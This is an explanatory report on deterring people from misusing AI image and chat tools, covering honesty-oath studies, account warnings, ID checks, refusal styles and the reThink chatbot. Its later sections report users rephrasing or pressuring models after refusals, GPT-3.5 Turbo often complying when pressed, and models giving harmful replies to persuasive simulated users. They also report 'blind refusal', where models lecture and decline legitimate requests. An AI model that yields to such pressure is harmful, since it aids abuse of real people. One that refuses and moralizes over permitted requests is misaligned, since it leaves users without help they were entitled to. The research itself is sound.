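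The companies' documents contain no figures on whether any of these measures lead users to make fewer harmful requests. If violations fell after a company introduced ID checks, the checks might have worked by stopping banned users from returning under a new name, without deterring anyone. That would be useful, but we would learn little from it about how an on-screen message affects someone who hasn't been banned.

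Bans also have less effect on people who have alternatives. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes covert influence operators and other malicious users who combine AI with ordinary websites and social media accounts, sometimes using different AI models for different parts of the work.

### Promising to be honest

The best evidence on self-image comes from an experiment on honesty oaths, which Janis Zickfeld and colleagues published in *Nature Human Behaviour*. More than 21,000 people in the UK and US did much the same tax task as in the experiments by Köbis and colleagues, but declared their income themselves (Young, 2025, *Do honesty oaths really make us behave honestly?*). A control group made no promise, and everyone else made one of 21 oaths.

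| What the oath emphasised | Result |
|---|---|
| Honestly reporting the final income from this task | Largest improvement |
| Misreporting income is forbidden | Second largest |
| A report is either honest or it isn't | Improvement |
| Lying means less money for the Red Cross | Improvement |
| How most other participants behave | Moderate improvement |
| Being an honest person | No detectable effect |
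| Guilt, or the threat to one's self-image | No detectable effect |
| Honesty's general value to society | No detectable effect |

An oath raised the share of income that people declared by 3.9 percentage points on average, and the most effective one raised it by 8.5, according to IESE Business School's *Honesty oaths can help companies curb dishonest behavior* (2025). Young reports that lost tax fell from 21% without an oath to 11.6% with the most effective one. Eleven of the 21 oaths had no detectable effect.

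The oaths about self-image failed, which seems odd if people stay honest to protect their self-image. Zickfeld's team thinks the clear, specific statements worked because they made it harder for people to justify a lie to themselves. Someone who has promised to be "an honest person" can decide that leaving out a little income is honest enough, but that is harder after promising to report the final income from the task. The die-roll experiments suggested the same thing, since people cheated less when they had to state the lie explicitly.

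A simpler explanation is that some participants thought under-reporting was an accepted move in the game and learned from the specific oaths that it wasn't. The success of the oath describing misreporting as forbidden fits this explanation at least as well. If so, the oaths worked partly by clarifying a rule and less through self-image. Either way, the practical advice is to name the act.

Making people retype the oath instead of ticking a box made two of the oaths more effective, including the best one. People were slightly more honest when they took the oath just before reporting their income, but that difference wasn't statistically significant.

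A much smaller experiment suggests that a promise's effect also depends on whether someone gets hurt. In *Can We Commit Future Managers to Honesty?*, some participants could sign a truth-telling oath before sending messages to another player. Overall, 41% of messages were dishonest with the oath and 56% without it, a difference that was only marginally significant. The oath reduced selfish lies, which cost the other player money, by more than half, but had much less effect on lies that benefited both players. Making a degrading picture of someone is more like a selfish lie, so a promise might have some effect there, at least on people who recognize that the picture hurts someone.

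### Reminders that didn't hold up

Earlier research made self-image look much easier to use. Nina Mazar, On Amir and Dan Ariely proposed in 2008 that people cheat only as much as they can while still seeing themselves as honest. In their best-known experiment, participants listed either the Ten Commandments or ten books they had read at school, then earned money for the number puzzles they said they had solved. Among participants who could cheat, those who had listed books claimed an average of 4.2 puzzles, and those who had listed the Commandments claimed 2.8.

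In *Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)*, Verschuere, Meijer and colleagues (2018) repeated the experiment with 4,674 people in 19 laboratories. This time the people who had listed the Commandments claimed 0.11 more puzzles (95% confidence interval from 0.09 fewer to 0.31 more). If the reminder reduces cheating at all, the reduction is too small to matter.

Another popular idea was to have people sign a declaration of honesty at the start of a form instead of at the end. A 2012 paper reported that this made people more honest, and governments put it into practice. All five of its authors later co-wrote *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020), which found that the position of the signature made no difference across six new studies with 5,794 people.

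Kristal and colleagues also found a problem in the original field experiment, in which drivers reported their mileage to an insurance company. The two groups' odometer readings differed by about 15,000 miles before the experiment began, so the assignment was almost certainly not random. *Clusterfake*, by Data Colada, a group of researchers who check published data, describes the experiment's data as fabricated. The journal published a retraction notice in September 2021, according to a statement on Many Co-Authors. These failures concern where people sign a declaration and don't show that signing one is useless. Kristal and colleagues say explicitly that they didn't test honesty oaths in general.

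One subtle reminder has worked better. In 2013 Christopher Bryan and colleagues reported that people cheated less when the instructions read "Don't be a cheater" than when they read "Don't cheat", apparently because people don't want to be cheaters. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Stage 2 Registered Report*, repeated one of Bryan's experiments with 768 people in Japan. Participants tossed a coin ten times at home and earned about 10 yen for each head they reported. Honest reports would average 5 heads. Reports averaged 5.33 heads with no reminder, 5.22 with "Don't cheat" and 4.86 with "Don't be a cheater".

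The difference between the two wordings was statistically significant, but at 0.22 standard deviations it was less than a third of the original 0.71. FORRT's *When cheating would make you a cheater*, an entry in a database of replications, lists another successful replication that also found a small effect. The wording therefore probably has an effect, though in Guo's experiment the difference was only about a third of a coin toss per person.

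A label could also be risky for someone who has already done what it describes. A student who made a fake nude last week and now reads "Don't be an abuser" may feel accused, or decide that he is one. Maruna and Copes's point about excuses applies here, since a person who still thinks "that isn't who I am" may find it easier to stop. The coin-toss experiments can't test this because participants saw the message before they cheated.

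### Two lines in a prompt box

Suppose an image tool refuses sexual edits but allows other edits to photos of real people. A student uploads a photo of a classmate and wants to make her look drunk at a party. The company could put this above the prompt box:

> We link every request to your account. We close accounts that make humiliating images of real people.

Or it could ask him to type this:

> I will not make an image of the person in this photo unless they have agreed to it.

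The first line works only if the student believes it. He already knows he has signed in, so the useful part of the line is the consequence it states. Theoharakis and colleagues' survey suggested that a clear rule does little unless people expect enforcement. On a service without accounts, or one reached through Tor, the student would have little reason to believe the line.

The company should also be careful about mentioning the police. Under its policy on government requests, OpenAI (2025) discloses user data only in response to valid legal process or in an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury. A company with similar rules could truthfully tell users that it may have to hand over records in a criminal case, but it shouldn't imply that a police officer reads every request.

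The Korean results suggest that the account line would have a small effect, mostly on people who seldom break the rules. It might also deter an opportunistic user who would lie in a pledge but doesn't want to lose the work saved in his account. A committed user could open another account or use another tool.

The pledge has the features that worked in the oath experiment. It names the act, the user types it, and it appears just before the request. A general line such as "I respect other people" would be easier to write for every product, but the experiment suggests that it would have no effect. The pledge is also a promise about the user's own conduct, whereas a consent box has him make a claim about the other person. If he hasn't asked the other person for consent, he can keep the promise only by asking or by dropping the request.

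The size of the effect is hard to predict. Even with the best oath, participants left more than half of the lost tax unpaid, and they had only a little money to gain. A student who wants a picture of a particular classmate may want it much more. The participants could also partly keep an oath by declaring more of their income, whereas the student either makes the picture or doesn't. On the other hand, he is thinking about a real person he knows, which could make his promise harder to break than one about tax in an experiment.

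The pledge therefore seems better for curious and opportunistic users who want to think well of themselves, while the account line is more useful against people who don't care about that but fear a ban. A randomized trial could compare them, but counting requests per account would favour the account line, because only the account line gives users a reason to switch accounts.

### What it costs to identify people

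Accountability also discourages people who have done nothing wrong. In the three weeks after the Korean law took effect, posts on the nickname forum fell from 462 to 388 a day, although the number of people posting barely changed. Activity recovered later, when political events gave people more to argue about. Cho and Kim's list of insulting expressions also included a vulgar nickname for the president, so part of the improvement they measured was people being more polite about politicians, which some would count as a loss.

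*Real Names and Responsible Speech* sets out the liberal argument that if authorities unmask anonymous users often and severely enough, they suppress more than bad speech. South Korea's Constitutional Court has similarly held that the constitution protects anonymous comments, according to Korea Economic Institute's *Calls to Ban Anonymous Online Comments Contradict Court Precedent*.

People ask chatbots things they would not post on a forum, so the effect on lawful questions could be larger. A novelist may want to know how a poisoning would look to a doctor, or a teenager whether the picture her friends made of her is illegal. Either might close the page after reading that the company links every request to an account. The company would then record fewer sensitive requests and might mistake this for a fall in abuse.

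Identity checks create a further risk because somebody has to store the documents. Poynter reported that hackers inundated Korean sites under the real-name law, presumably because users' identities were valuable. Anthropic leaves ID images with Persona and limits by contract what Persona can do with them, but this protects users only if Persona keeps the images secure. ID Tech Wire's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona* notes that Governor Tony Evers of Wisconsin vetoed a state age-verification bill in April 2026 over the privacy risks of collecting IDs and biometric data.

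Identity cues may do the most harm to people looking for help. A man who worries about his sexual interest in children but hasn't acted on it needs to be able to tell someone without fearing arrest. Anonymity probably contributed to the high rate of clicks for help on Ahmia. A user thinking about suicide may have similar fears. OpenAI doesn't automatically refer such conversations to the police, according to CADE's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action*, but a frightened user who has just read a notice about accounts and bans is unlikely to know that.

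A company can reduce these problems by showing the account line only beside actions that could hurt someone else, such as editing a photo of another person, and keeping it off pages that offer help. It could also link to an outside helpline that takes anonymous calls and never receives the user's account details. The pledge raises fewer of these problems because it collects no identity data. But it takes an honest user several seconds to type, so it would quickly become tiresome if users had to type it before every edit.

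## What the model says back: refusals, explanations and referrals

A student may ignore the account line, upload his classmate's photo and ask the tool to undress her. The model's reply is then the company's last chance to influence him before he rephrases the request, gives up or goes elsewhere. Unlike a notice written in advance, the reply can address what he typed, such as the excuse that it's only a joke.

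### Six kinds of reply

| Kind of reply | Example for the classmate's photo |
|---|---|
| Flat refusal | I can't help with that. |
| Refusal with reasons | I can't make this image. She is a real person, and a fake nude could humiliate her. |
| Partial or safe answer | I can't undress anyone in a photo, but I can explain what the law says about fake nudes. |
| Challenge to the excuse | You wrote that it's a joke. Would she laugh if the whole class saw it? |
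| Referral to help | If you're worried about why you want this, you can talk to a confidential helpline. |
| Warning of account action | This request breaks our rules. We may close your account if you try again. |

A company can combine several of these responses in one reply, but which ones fit depends on the request. A model can explain how romance scams work without writing a scam message. A request for a nude picture of a classmate has no harmless part, so the partial answer in the table is an offer to do something else. The model can challenge an excuse only if the user has given one, and a warning about the account is worth sending only if it's true.

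### What OpenAI and Anthropic have published

OpenAI sets out how its models should reply in the Model Spec, which it calls its formal framework for model behaviour (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). Under the October 2025 version, the model should refuse when a user reveals an illicit aim, even if it would give someone else the same information (OpenAI, 2025). For example, it should tell a user the volume of a spherical bomb with a radius of one metre, but refuse the same calculation to a user who is buying explosives for the bomb. Although the formula is in school textbooks, helping would implicitly endorse the plan.

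The refusal can mention that the act is illegal, describe possible consequences or suggest an alternative, but it shouldn't shame the user or talk down to them. In one of OpenAI's examples, which is close to the classmate case, a user taunts a boy at school for being gay and wants new taunts. The recommended reply declines to write taunts about someone's identity and offers jokes that don't put anyone down. OpenAI also draws what it calls a hard line against sexual deepfakes.

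When a request is ambiguous and otherwise allowed, the model should assume good intentions and help. It should never decide whether to refuse by asking what the user intends. This rule against asking seems sensible, since a question like "do you plan to build it?" would stop only people who answer honestly.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's intentions for its model, and the company uses it in training. Under the constitution, Claude doesn't have to explain why it declines a request, but it must be open about not helping and mustn't pass off a deliberately weak answer as its best (quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*).

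### Safe completions

OpenAI trained its earlier models to decide whether to answer or refuse a request, which made them sensitive to wording. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* describes how OpenAI's o3 model fully answered a technical question about igniting fireworks material, then flatly refused a blunter request for the same facts. For GPT-5, released in 2025, OpenAI switched to a method that evaluates the answer instead of the request.

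During training, each answer gets a safety score *s* and a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1. The model's reward is the two multiplied together:

r = h × s

In an example with invented scores, complete instructions for something dangerous score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A flat refusal scores 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. A refusal that explains the danger and offers a safe alternative scores 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.6. The model therefore learns to prefer the more helpful refusal.

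OpenAI compared GPT-5 and o3 on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. GPT-5's replies were safe more often, by 9 percentage points on ambiguous prompts and 10 on malicious ones. The two models differ in many ways, so OpenAI also trained a pair that differed only in the safety method. On malicious prompts, the model trained with safe completion scored more than a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale and was about as safe as the other. Part of this gain comes from the scale itself, which gives a flat refusal the lowest score by definition.

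Human reviewers, who hadn't made the requests themselves, also preferred the new style. In the matched pair, they found the safe-completion reply more helpful 53% of the time and the older style 30% of the time. The new models' failures were also usually milder. Among unsafe replies to risky biology prompts, 14.7% of GPT-5's could have led to moderate or severe harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

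The change matters most for ambiguous questions and less for the student. OpenAI's policy is still to refuse courteously when a user clearly intends harm, so the student would get a short reason and perhaps an alternative instead of one curt line. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a similar approach that keeps the refusal and adds an explanation and constructive suggestions.

### Which refusals people like

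In *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 480 American adults asked a chatbot neutral-sounding questions while playing someone with a good or bad reason for asking. One question was about classic jokes, which the person was either collecting for a light-hearted book or planning to rework to offend people. Each participant rated eight ready-made replies.

Participants liked full answers best, even when they were playing someone with bad intentions. Among the refusals, they preferred a partial answer that gave general information but nothing usable. It lowered their positive ratings less than half as much as a flat refusal did. Refusals with reasons came in between. The motive of the person they played made almost no difference overall.

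Participants liked partial answers more than any other kind of refusal, though these were the least open about withholding information. Zheng and colleagues made them deliberately vague and didn't tell users that anything was missing. Anthropic's rule wouldn't allow that if the answer implied that it was the best Claude could do. The closest honest alternative in the experiment was to decline and offer related information, which participants liked less. Partial answers may appeal partly because people don't notice the refusal.

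Explanations may also help less when refusals are frequent. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 599 people rate answers from a chatbot that never, occasionally or often refused. An explanation made people more satisfied with occasional refusals but not with frequent ones. The chatbot refused because it lacked information, not because a request was harmful, so the result may not apply to refusals of harmful requests. Participants were also more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than true ones, so satisfaction is a poor measure of a reply's quality.

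None of these experiments recorded whether people tried again after a refusal. Someone may repeat the request or give up, whether they found the refusal polite or infuriating.

### What people do after a refusal

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used public logs of real conversations with 15 models to estimate how a refusal affected whether the person sent another message. Because models' replies involve some randomness, the same model sometimes refuses one person and answers another who has typed almost the same thing, and Kireyev compared such cases. A company can't easily test this by refusing people at random, because it would have to fulfil risky requests for everyone else.

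Thirteen of the comparisons were precise enough to be useful. In seven of them, a refusal reduced the share of people who carried on by about 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect.

Kireyev treats these departures as a bad outcome, because companies want to keep their users. Some may be successes for prevention, though. The logs don't show whether a user who left was a frustrated novelist, had thought better of a cruel request, or had opened another tool. Many of the requests were probably innocent, since the analysis included anything with even a very low score from an automated moderation system.

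Most people who continued after a refusal hadn't accepted it. Excluding blank messages, 58% repeated or rephrased the request, and another 20% tried to trick or pressure the model. Only 6.5% tried to trick or pressure it after getting an answer.

However, the published counts imply that people sent another message in only about 14% of refused conversations (3,046 of 22,242). Roughly one refused conversation in ten therefore contained a visible second attempt. In Grosse and Ebert's survey, about two thirds of people who had met a refusal had tried to get past one. The two findings are compatible because the survey covered everything people remembered doing, while Kireyev looked only at the next message. Anyone who repeated the request in a new conversation would also appear to have stopped.

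With a November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo, short refusals reduced further messages by 16.6 points and long ones by 9.6. The curt refusals that people dislike may be better at ending a conversation. But nobody assigned the styles at random, and the model may have given short and long refusals to different kinds of request. A long refusal also gives people more to reply to, such as an offer of something else.

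Repeating a refusal word for word may not help. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) describes how users respond by either escalating or leaving. It recommends acknowledging the user's point of view and steering the conversation somewhere useful, but this is design advice, not a tested way of preventing harm.

A company could compare these styles without fulfilling any harmful requests. It would refuse everyone who asks for a sexual deepfake, vary the wording at random, and count the accounts with another such request in the following month. No such trial appears to have been published.

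### The reThink chatbot

The closest field evidence comes from Pornhub's British site. From February 2021, people who searched for terms linked to CSAM saw a warning. In March 2022 the site added a chatbot called reThink, which told these users that such material was illegal and directed them to Stop It Now, an anonymous support service. The chatbot's replies were scripted, and about 80% of the people who used it clicked buttons instead of typing.

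Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues (2024), in *reThink Chatbot Evaluation*, reported these results up to August 2023:

| Outcome | Number |
|---|---|
| Times the chatbot appeared | About 2.8 million |
| Requests for more information | 1,656 |
| Click-throughs to the Stop It Now website | 490 |
| Calls and chats to the helpline that probably followed | About 68, from 46 people |

The chatbot therefore appeared about 1,700 times for each request for information and 5,700 times for each click-through. Even Google's warning box did much better, leading to a click for help in 0.73% of sessions. Responses to reThink also fell over time, perhaps because the same people kept seeing it.

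About 82% of sessions with a warning had only one, meaning that the person made no further flagged search. Scanlan and colleagues call this the "desist group", but the same pattern could appear without any warning, because many people search for something once and move on. Some of the flagged terms were also ambiguous. To tell whether the warnings made a difference, the researchers would need the same figure from before February 2021, and they had no data from that period.

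Pornhub's data also count sessions rather than people. The site tracked each session with a browser cookie, so someone who switched to a private window or another device would start a new one. A man who saw the warning on his laptop and repeated the search on his phone would count as two people who had each stopped.

The chatbot always appeared with a warning, so the best way to isolate its effect is to compare periods with and without the chatbot. The partners switched it off for most of July 2023, and that month can be compared with earlier Julys.

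| Month | What people saw | Flagged searches per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | Warning only | 101 |
| July 2022 | Warning and chatbot | 80 |
| July 2023 | Reworded warning, with the chatbot off for most of the month | 88 |

Flagged searches were lowest in the July with the chatbot, as one would expect if it helped. But the two Julys without it differ by 13 searches per 100,000, more than the difference of about 8 between July 2022 and July 2023. Something else evidently changed the numbers by at least as much as the chatbot may have. One possibility is the wording of the warning, which the partners changed in both May and June 2023.

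The data are also missing from 15 January to 7 March 2022, leaving only three days of records just before the chatbot's launch. The partners' counts of how often the chatbot appeared ranged from 2.2 million to 2.8 million. The evaluation supports the idea that searches for CSAM fell while the warning and chatbot were in use, but it can't show how much of the fall either one caused.

Many people who triggered a warning stayed on the site. About 37% of warned sessions began with a flagged search. These sessions had far fewer searches than other warned sessions but a similar number of videos. If these users settled for legal videos, that is a good outcome for children. The data can't show whether they also looked for CSAM elsewhere.

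### When people reply to the chatbot

Scanlan and colleagues could read only 132 of roughly 1,650 conversations. The chatbot handled badly about half of those in which people typed instead of using buttons. Some people swore at it or insisted that they had done nothing wrong. One asked why he liked young girls. The service exists to answer questions like this, but the script had no good reply.

A modern language model could probably do better by recognising that question as a request for help and putting the person in touch with a counsellor. However, a counsellor has to be available, and the helpline closed at 9 p.m. or earlier, while the chatbot was busiest at about 10 p.m.

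Current models differ in how long they keep recommending help. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) examines conversations in which a user with suicidal thoughts turned down outside help ten times. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending it almost every time. Four Claude models rarely did, but they asked about the user's safety in nearly every reply. Only 2% of the 8,818 replies that urged the user to get help included a question about what was stopping them.

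Those users were at risk of hurting themselves, so the results don't show how people who want to hurt someone else would react. But asking about obstacles seems useful for both groups. A man who is afraid that a helpline will report him needs to be told that it is anonymous, not just given the phone number again.

### Whether a model should argue back

A model could also try to talk the user out of the request. There is good evidence that conversations with AI can change what people believe. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported in 2024 that a short discussion with GPT-4 Turbo about a conspiracy theory people had described reduced their belief in it by about a fifth, and that the effect lasted at least two months. Unlike a leaflet or a fixed notice, the model could respond to each person's own evidence.

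In the same way, a model could correct a student's belief that a fake nude is harmless. If he switched to another excuse, such as saying he would keep the picture to himself, the model could answer that too, which a short notice has no room to do.

But believing in a conspiracy theory is different from wanting a picture. Most people who hold a false belief want their beliefs to be true, so they have some reason to listen to evidence. The student can accept that the picture would hurt his classmate and still want it. Correcting a belief that the picture is harmless stops him only if he needed that belief as an excuse. The participants in the conspiracy experiment had also agreed to a discussion, while the student can close the window as soon as the model disagrees with him.

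*Taming Toxic Talk* is the best test of whether such conversations change conduct, and its results are discouraging. Some participants expressed regret when chatbots talked to them about their toxic comments, but their toxic behaviour over the following month didn't change significantly compared with a control group's. People who post insults out of habit may sincerely regret one and still post more.

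An argument can also make people more determined, as some of the anti-piracy threats apparently did. *Polite But Boring?* (2026) tests how people react when a chatbot uses direct, polite or other styles to challenge something they intend to do. Its participants imagined choices such as ordering a salty meal against dietary advice. These choices are closer to the classmate case than belief in a conspiracy theory is, because they involve something a person wants, but ordering a salty meal doesn't harm anyone else.

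If a company lets its model argue with users, the refusal shouldn't depend on who wins. In *Useless but Safe?*, models gave more harmful replies once simulated users had explained themselves, and a student with a good story could get one the same way. The model can discuss the picture for as long as he likes without offering to make it. It should probably also keep its own argument brief, because a user who already wants to stop doesn't need to be persuaded.

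### False alarms and lectures

Any reply that assumes bad intentions will also reach innocent people. Suppose 1 in 1,000 requests to a chatbot is harmful, and a detector catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. In 100,000 requests, it would flag 90 harmful ones and 999 innocent ones. If each flag led to a warning about the user's account, about 11 warnings would be sent over innocent requests for every one sent over a harmful request.

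The harm from a false alarm depends on the reply. A nurse who asks about overdoses and gets a flat refusal loses time and has to look elsewhere, perhaps while a patient needs her. If the model also threatens to close her account, she may stop asking such questions at all. A safe partial answer does the least damage because it may contain most of what she needs. Some people who called Stop It Now after a warning panicked that they would be put on a watch list or jailed, and several said nothing like it had happened to them before. Some may have been lying, but a frightening message can distress people who made one bad search.

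Companies can reduce the offense to honest users by matching the reply to how certain they are that a request is harmful. A request to undress someone in a photo is clear enough for a firm refusal. For an ambiguous question, the reply could state what the model will and won't provide without implying that the user has bad intentions. An honest user can accept "I can explain how these scams work, but I won't write one to send" more easily than a paragraph about the victims of fraud.

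Moralizing about a rule is worse when the rule itself is wrong. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) cites research on "blind refusal", in which models decline to help people get around a rule whether it is just, unjust or absurd. For example, a tenant whose landlord has banned all visitors may have a good reason to ask how to have a friend over, and a model that responds with a lecture about obeying rules is making an ethical mistake.

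### Rephrasing and other tools

If a refusal identifies the detail that triggered it, a dishonest user can leave that detail out of the next request. Explaining the harm is safer, because "this would humiliate her" is true however the user words the request. A model that evaluates its own output should also be harder to get around than one that evaluates the wording of the request, although OpenAI's results show that safe completions still fail sometimes.

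When a model refuses inconsistently, people learn that a refusal may be temporary and persist, even if the model gives no reasons. In one set of conversations with GPT-3.5 Turbo, users who kept pressing after a refusal frequently got what they had asked for. For serious requests, refusing every time may therefore matter more than wording the refusal well.

A mainstream model can't respond to requests made on a tool without safeguards, such as the undressing site the student may find next, which is a reason to make its one reply to him useful. A flat refusal only stops him from getting the picture from that model. A sentence about his classmate might still influence him after he leaves, though nobody has measured whether it does.
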